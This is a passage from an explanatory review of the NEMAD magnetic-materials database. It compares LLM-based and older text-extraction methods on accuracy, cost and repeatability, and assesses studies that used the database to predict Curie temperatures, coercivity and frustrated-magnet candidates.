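| Court and Cole | Curie and Néel temperatures | 73% | 56% | 200 records for precision, 50 articles for recall |
| Kelly and Cole | Curie and Néel temperatures | 72% | 61% | 230 articles |
| Gilligan and colleagues | Curie temperatures | 67% | 31% | 200 abstracts |
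| Yuan and colleagues | Magnetocaloric properties | 85% | Not reported | 200 records |
| Polak and Morgan | Bulk modulus | 90.8% | 87.7% | Restricted test set |
| NEMAD, 2024 version | Magnetic and structural properties | 97% | Not reported | 200 records |

These results don't reliably rank the methods, because the studies judged accuracy by different criteria. Court and Cole counted a record as wrong if any part of it was wrong. Yuan and colleagues required the material's name to match both its Curie temperature and its magnetocaloric value. NEMAD's criterion is unclear. Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, note that most teams also compile their own test sets because the field has no broad standard one.

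ChemDataExtractor's precision varies widely with the task. It was above 90% for organic materials, but Court and Cole measured 66% when they applied its existing rules to magnetic transition temperatures. A later version reached 82% on thermoelectric data.

A team can also raise precision by accepting lower recall. When Gilligan and colleagues kept only sentences with one compound and one temperature, precision rose from 67% to 82%, but recall fell from 31% to 20%. They would have discarded the sample sentence.

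Ning and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running several tools on the same 200 papers. These are the results for band gaps, with each tool's computing time relative to the BERT workflow:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDataExtractor | 43% | 9% | 185 |
| BERT workflow | 39% | 10% | 1 |
| ChatExtract with Qwen2.5 | 43% | 20% | 65 |
| LangChain with Llama 3.1 | 53% | 12% | 17 |

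LangChain is a framework that selects segments by vector search, as GPTArticleExtractor did. The LangChain row is for the version with the highest precision.

All of these scores are far lower than those in the first table, partly because the test was strict. An answer of "1.45 eV" counted as wrong if the paper gave "~1.45 eV", and ChemDataExtractor, the BERT workflow and ChatExtract couldn't extract data from tables in this set-up. Ning and colleagues also replaced ChatExtract's GPT-4 with smaller open models, so its 20% recall doesn't contradict Polak and Morgan's 87.7%. With only 200 papers, the differences in precision between these four tools are within the margin of error. The test is therefore only weak evidence that prompted models are better than the older methods, and it provides little evidence about GPT-4o.

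Court and Cole's database is probably the fairest comparison for NEMAD, since both teams checked 200 records from a finished magnetic database. Different scoring rules alone are unlikely to explain the gap between NEMAD's 97% and Court and Cole's 73%. Even if NEMAD's figure applies to single fields and their errors are independent, about 91% of records (0.97³) would have the correct composition, value and unit.

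Indirect evidence also suggests that NEMAD missed less. The 2024 version has roughly 16,800 distinct compositions from about 40,000 articles, or 42 per 100 articles. Kelly and Cole extracted 18,819 unique compounds from 108,181 articles, or 17 per 100. The two teams used different search terms and partly different publishers, so some of this difference may come from the articles rather than the extraction.

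### Cost, repeatability and new properties

The older methods are cheaper to run but take more work to set up. Training each of Gilligan and colleagues' BERT models took less than 30 minutes on one graphics processor, but labelling the text for a new property took about a week. ChemDataExtractor can require a new set of rules for a new property, although the newer Snowball avoids much of that work when authors report the property in familiar ways.

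Prompts are easier to change, which is probably why NEMAD covers coercivity, magnetization and crystal structure while Kelly and Cole's dataset covers only two temperatures. But to add a property, the team still has to run the model over the articles again and check the new column by hand. A prompt that works well for Curie temperatures might do badly on coercivity, where the measurement conditions matter more.

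The fees that worried Gilligan and colleagues in 2023 have become manageable, at an estimated $1,000–2,000 for NEMAD's input. Using several prompts per article costs more. Lu's superconductor database took 115,435 model calls and 730 million tokens, about 630 million of them input. At GPT-4o's later price of $2.50 per million, that input would cost about $1,600. Lu reduced the bill by asking about some subjects only when the article mentioned them. Ghosh found a smaller model, GPT-4.1 Mini, nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1 at a fraction of the cost.

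Repeatability is a stronger argument for the older methods. Anyone can archive a set of rules or a trained BERT model and run it again years later. NEMAD's team used commercial models that run on OpenAI's and Google's computers, and if a company withdraws one, nobody outside it can repeat the extraction exactly. The existing entries would still be usable, and readers could check them against the articles. But the team would have to use a different model for new articles, and that model might make different mistakes, so an apparent change in the data over time could be due to the switch.

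Downloadable language models offer a compromise. Ning and colleagues ran theirs locally with the randomness setting at zero, which makes a model give the same output each time, and found that the setting didn't significantly affect accuracy. Old software can also be hard to run. They could run ChemDataExtractor only in a simulated older environment, which explains its slow time in the table.

The input files also have to stay the same. When Ning and colleagues switched from the publishers' PDFs to the preprint versions of the same papers, the F1 score for ChatExtract with Qwen2.5 fell from 27% to 18%.

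### The criticism from January 2026

In a January 2026 preprint, Schoener and colleagues write that NEMAD's technique "shows promise" but that the database lacks accurate crystal structures for training advanced models. They object that magnetism depends on where the atoms are, and a formula with a space group leaves out much of that information. They don't dispute the accuracy of the extracted temperatures.

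To test this, they trained their neural network on the full structures they had matched to NEMAD's entries. The table compares the network's average errors with those of simpler models trained on NEMAD alone.

| Training data | Curie temperature error | Néel temperature error |
|---|---|---|
| NEMAD alone | 56 K | 38 K |
| Structures matched by composition | 44.7 K | 28.9 K |
| Structures matched by composition and space group | 37.3 K | 22.6 K |

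The improvement is large, but the structures may not account for all of it. The network is a different kind of model from those trained on NEMAD alone, and the matched data include only compounds with known structures, whose properties may be easier to predict. A fairer test would train both kinds of model on the same matched compounds.

The criticism is reasonable, but it applies even more to the alternatives. Court and Cole, Kelly and Cole, and Gilligan and colleagues recorded only compounds and temperatures, without space groups. NEMAD's space groups made the stricter match possible, which gave the lowest errors. A better prompt would probably not have supplied the missing structures, since many articles don't list every atom's position in the text.

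## How is the database made public, and what has it been used for?

The New Hampshire team publishes NEMAD on a website, nemad.org, which Zhang built. According to Itani and colleagues, visitors can explore the materials, see each one's properties and retrieve the data. In the university's announcement, Itani calls it "a single, searchable database". This public access allowed Schoener and colleagues to test NEMAD's structural data.

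Readers can check an entry by following its DOI to the source article. The DOI doesn't point to a specific page or table, so finding one coercivity value in a long paper can take some searching. The articles behind the 2024 version come from Elsevier journals, many of which require a subscription, so readers without one may see only the abstract.

### Downloads, licence and code

Outside researchers have worked with thousands of NEMAD records at once, so there must be some way to get the records in bulk. Ajaib and colleagues started with the entire 2024 version, and Mahata and Priefer selected their records from what they call the publicly released data. Neither group explains whether it downloaded a single file from the website or collected the records another way.

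The database's licence is unclear. The 2024 preprint has no statement on data or code availability, and the university's announcement doesn't mention a licence. Anyone who wants to clean the data and republish it needs to know the terms. Ajaib and colleagues, for example, put their project's data and code on GitHub.

The preprint doesn't point to a public copy of the team's own code either. It lists the main settings of the prediction models, so another group could rebuild them approximately. Rebuilding the extraction process would be harder because the preprint quotes only one of the prompts.

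A version history with dated version numbers would help readers tell which records a study used. Burganova and colleagues, for example, cite the 2025 journal paper, but their count of more than 33,000 records doesn't match the paper's count. The preprint doesn't describe a way to report errors, but it gives email addresses for all three authors, so users could write to them.

### How the team's models make predictions

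The team used NEMAD to train models that predict a material's magnetic type and transition temperature from its formula. The method described below is from the 2024 preprint. It may have changed in the 2025 version, whose abstract gives only the results.

A program first converts each formula into numbers. In La<sub>0.7</sub>Sr<sub>0.3</sub>MnO<sub>3</sub>, 14% of the atoms are lanthanum, 6% strontium, 20% manganese and 60% oxygen. The average atomic number is therefore:

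(0.14 × 57) + (0.06 × 38) + (0.20 × 25) + (0.60 × 8) = 20.06

The program calculates similar averages for properties such as atomic weight and magnetic moment. It also calculates the total share of rare earths and the combined share of iron, cobalt and nickel. The most accurate temperature model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Two samples with the same formula always get the same prediction, even if laboratories prepared them differently.

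A separate model sorts materials into ferromagnets, antiferromagnets and non-magnets. It correctly classified 90% of the materials the team kept out of training, whereas always answering "ferromagnet" would be right for about 42%. The labels for the magnetic materials come from experimental reports, but those for the added non-magnetic materials, about 40% of the total, come from DFT calculations. Itani and colleagues' statement that this model, unlike earlier ones, learned only from experimental reports is therefore true only of the magnetic materials.

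| Result | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average Curie temperature error | 62 K | 56 K |
| Average Néel temperature error | 32 K | 38 K |
| Ferromagnetic candidates predicted above 500 K | 62 | 25 |
| Antiferromagnetic candidates predicted above 100 K | 19 | 13 |

In the 2024 version, the first models underestimated Curie temperatures above 500 K, so the team randomly removed 3,674 compositions with Curie temperatures below 300 K, leaving 8,249. XGBoost's average error then fell from 66 K to 62 K, and its R², which measures how much of the variation between materials a model explains, rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

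Part of the improvement in R² comes from removing cold materials from the test. This spreads the remaining temperatures more widely, which raises R² even if the errors stay the same size. A calculation from the preprint's figures indicates that the wider spread alone would have raised R² to about 0.83 or 0.84, so it accounts for roughly half of the gain.

The errors were also uneven. XGBoost came within 50 K of the recorded Curie temperature for 63% of the test materials, so most of its errors were smaller than average and a minority were much larger.

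The Curie temperature error fell between the two versions, and the Néel temperature error rose. The team presumably tested each version's models on that version's data, so these changes don't show whether the models got better or worse. For instance, a larger share of antiferromagnets with high Néel temperatures could increase the average error in kelvin.

### The 25 candidates are predictions

To find candidates for the 2024 version, the team downloaded magnetic compounds from the Materials Project and removed any that were already in NEMAD. It kept 602 ferromagnets and 237 antiferromagnets whose Materials Project label matched its classifier's prediction, then predicted their transition temperatures. A ferromagnet counted as a candidate if both XGBoost and a group of 30 neural networks predicted a Curie temperature above 500 K.

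The rule for antiferromagnets was looser because only XGBoost had to predict a Néel temperature above 100 K. The preprint's main text lists nine of the 19 candidates, and the neural networks predicted temperatures below 100 K for four of those nine. For TiFeO<sub>3</sub>, XGBoost predicted 137 K and the neural networks predicted 60 K.

The 2025 version has fewer candidates of both types. If the team again removed compounds already in the database, a larger NEMAD would have left fewer to screen. Changes to the models could also have shortened the lists.

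In the university's announcement, Potier writes that the 25 compounds "remain magnetic even at high temperatures". This presents a prediction as an observation. With an average error of 56 K, a compound predicted to have a Curie temperature of 520 K could easily lose its ferromagnetism below 500 K, and if the classifier got its type wrong, it may not be a ferromagnet at all. The announcement doesn't mention any measurements of the 25 compounds. In the 2024 preprint, Itani and colleagues call their list "yet to be verified by experiments" and encourage others to test it. A laboratory would have to make each compound, confirm its crystal structure and measure its magnetization while heating it.

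Some of the 25 may also have been known already, although the announcement calls them "previously unrecognized". At least one of the 2024 candidates was already well known. It is MnCo<sub>2</sub>Si, which physicists usually write as Co<sub>2</sub>MnSi, and its measured Curie temperature is about 985 K. The team's three models predicted 662 K, 823 K and 991 K. The last prediction, from XGBoost, is very close, but the team had rediscovered a known magnet that was apparently missing from NEMAD.

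### Why a high Curie temperature isn't enough

A compound with a confirmed Curie temperature above 500 K might still not make a useful permanent magnet. Iron stays ferromagnetic up to 1,043 K, about 400 K higher than a neodymium magnet, but a weak reverse field can demagnetize it.

A strong permanent magnet also needs a large magnetization, strong magnetic anisotropy (a preference for magnetization along one crystal direction) and a grain structure that gives it high coercivity. Co<sub>2</sub>MnSi is cubic, so several crystal directions are equivalent and its anisotropy is weak.

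Itani and colleagues acknowledge that permanent magnet research needs data on magnetization, coercivity and anisotropy. The 2024 version of the database has columns for the first two but not anisotropy, and the team screened candidates only by magnetic type and transition temperature.

Cost matters as well, since the project aims to replace expensive rare earths. The 2024 candidates include Fe<sub>3</sub>RhN and LiFeRh<sub>2</sub>, which contain rhodium, and Fe<sub>3</sub>PdN, which contains palladium. Rhodium and palladium are precious metals, so these compounds are unlikely to make cheap magnets for cars or wind turbines.

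### Searching for soft magnets

In October 2026, Mahata and Priefer used NEMAD to search for soft magnetic alloys without rare earths. Manufacturers use soft magnets in transformers and in the cores of electric motors. A high Curie temperature and low coercivity are a good combination for a soft magnet, which has to reverse its magnetization easily.

They needed records with both a Curie temperature and a coercivity, and found 1,736. That is only 2.6% of the entries in the 2025 version, which they probably used. The records include ferrimagnets and antiferromagnets as well as ordinary magnetic alloys, so not all of them describe the kind of material they wanted.

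After cleaning, the coercivities ranged from 0.01 to 90,000 Oe, so Mahata and Priefer trained their models to predict the logarithm of the coercivity. On this scale, predictions of 5 Oe and 20 Oe are equally wrong if the true value is 10 Oe, because each is off by a factor of two.

Mahata and Priefer also tested how much the models depended on having the same formula in their training data. Usually, researchers assign records to the training and test sets at random. If NEMAD has three records for one alloy, two may go into the training set and the third into the test set, where the model can do well because it has memorized the alloy. Mahata and Priefer compared this with a stricter test, repeated 20 times, that kept all the records for a formula in the same set.

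| Test | Test records with a formula also used in training | Average Curie error | Typical coercivity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 150 of 343 | 93 K | Factor of 3.3 |
| Formulas kept together | None | 114 K | Factor of 3.9 |
| Always predicting the training average, formulas kept together | None | 231 K | Factor of 10.9 |

The models learned something useful, since their errors were far smaller than if they had always predicted the average. But they did worse on unfamiliar formulas, which are what a search for new materials involves.

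Even the stricter test may be too easy, because the training data can still include alloys closely related to the test alloys. Mahata and Priefer cite an earlier study of superconductors in which R² fell from 0.87 with random splits to 0.30 when the researchers kept whole groups of chemically similar materials out of the training data.

This also affects how to read the New Hampshire team's own scores. The team used each composition only once, so the same formula couldn't appear in both the training and test sets, but two compounds from the same family with slightly different proportions could. Ajaib and colleagues' best model, trained on the 2024 version, predicted Curie temperatures with an average error of 51 K according to their table, or 54 K according to their text. On a separate collection of Curie temperatures, the error was about 91 K. Some of the increase may come from differences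 in how the two collections were compiled, but a user screening new compounds should probably expect errors closer to 91 K than to 51 K.

### What the coercivity model learned

Mahata and Priefer's results show the limits of predicting coercivity from a chemical formula. Adding averages of elemental properties slightly improved the Curie temperature predictions, raising R² from 0.600 to 0.630, but didn't improve the coercivity predictions.

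The coercivity model relied heavily on the amounts of samarium, neodymium, phosphorus and boron. Samarium and neodymium are typical of permanent magnets, and phosphorus and boron are common in magnetically soft alloys with very fine grains or no crystal structure. The model's predictions therefore depended partly on which family a material belonged to. They are useful for a rough ranking, but the model can't distinguish two samples of the same alloy that were heated differently.

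The model's typical error is a factor of 3.9, close to the typical 4.2-fold gap between the highest and lowest coercivities recorded for the same formula. The two figures measure slightly different things, but their closeness suggests that a better algorithm wouldn't help much without information on heat treatment, grain size and measurement temperature.

Mahata and Priefer's working file had none of this information. It also lacked the source identifiers, so they couldn't test whether the models would work on articles that had contributed no training data.

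### From 20,000 alloys to 127

Mahata and Priefer then generated 20,000 random alloys of iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese, aluminium and silicon, with an emphasis on iron and cobalt. The models predicted a Curie temperature above 1,000 K and a coercivity below 100 Oe for only 11 of them.

None of the 11 alloys passed when Mahata and Priefer allowed for the uncertainty of the predictions. Their ranges, intended to contain the true value about 90% of the time, extended 277 K above and below each predicted Curie temperature. An alloy would therefore need a prediction of at least 1,277 K to be reasonably certain of exceeding 1,000 K, but the highest prediction among the 11 was 1,070 K.

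With the coercivity limit still at 100 Oe, and after excluding alloys too unlike the training data, 899 alloys passed when the minimum required temperature was 500 K, 127 at 600 K, three at 650 K and none at 700 K.

The highest-ranked of the 127 candidates contains about 47% iron, 24% cobalt, 19% nickel, 9% silicon and 1.5% aluminium. Its predicted Curie temperature is 940 K, with a lower limit of 663 K. Its predicted coercivity is 6 Oe, with an upper limit of 98 Oe. A common cutoff for soft magnets is about 12.6 Oe, so the alloy could pass the screening and still not be soft. According to Mahata and Priefer, nobody has yet tested the 127 candidates experimentally. The models also didn't account for strength, electrical resistance or energy losses, which matter in a motor too.

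The study's physics calculations support only part of the prediction. DFT gave large magnetic moments, from 1.83 to 2.30 Bohr magnetons per atom, for iron and three ordered iron-cobalt structures. In simulations of how heat disturbs these moments, iron lost nearly all its magnetization by about 1,110 K, close to its measured Curie temperature, and the compound FeCo did so by about 1,245 K.

These results make high Curie temperatures plausible for alloys rich in iron and cobalt. But the heat simulations used simpler materials than the six-element candidates, and the calculations didn't estimate coercivity. Mahata and Priefer also ran DFT on three alloys similar to their top candidates, each in two crystal structures. The two versions of each alloy had slightly different compositions, so the calculations couldn't establish which structure was more stable.

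### Frustrated magnets and crystal-structure models

Burganova and colleagues used NEMAD to search for frustrated magnets. Their models covering all types of compound had average errors of 43 K for Néel temperatures and 63 K for Curie–Weiss temperatures, which they had for only 2,378 compounds. Models for particular chemical families often did better.

They applied the best models to about 67,000 Materials Project compounds that weren't in their NEMAD data. They looked for a high ratio of the two temperatures and penalized compounds whose predictions were uncertain. This produced 20 candidates.

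Other researchers had already measured some of the 20, so the predictions could be checked against their results. For the chromium sulfide Ba(Cr<sub>5</sub>S<sub>8</sub>)<sub>2</sub>, the models predicted a Curie–Weiss temperature of −636 K and a Néel temperature of 56 K. The measured values are −650 K and 63 K. The ratio of the two temperatures, ignoring sign, is 11.4 for the predicted values and 10.3 for the measured ones.

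A good ratio can also come from poor temperature predictions. For Sr<sub>2</sub>ScOsO<sub>6</sub>, the paper's table repeats the measured temperatures from the row above, but the percentage errors beside them imply true values of about −606 K and 92 K. The models predicted −385 K and 45.5 K. Both predictions were much too close to zero, so the errors partly cancelled in the ratio, which still classed the compound as frustrated. Burganova and colleagues found no relevant magnetic literature for nine of the 20 candidates, so new measurements would be most informative for those nine.

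They also tried adding crystal symmetry and other structural data to their models and found no measurable improvement. Schoener and colleagues, however, saw large improvements when they used atomic positions. They reduced the Néel temperature error a little further, from 22.6 K to 22.0 K, by starting with a network already trained to predict how much energy compounds release when they form.

Their comparison has two weaknesses besides the different sets of compounds. Their scores for NEMAD alone are identical to those in the abstract of the 2025 version, so they apparently copied them instead of retraining the simpler models on their own data. Several crystal-structure files could also match the same NEMAD entry, and the paper doesn't mention keeping those files together when dividing the data, so the network may have trained on one file for a compound and been tested on another with the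 same temperature. Repeating the test with each formula kept on one side of the split, as Mahata and Priefer did, would show how much of the improvement remains.
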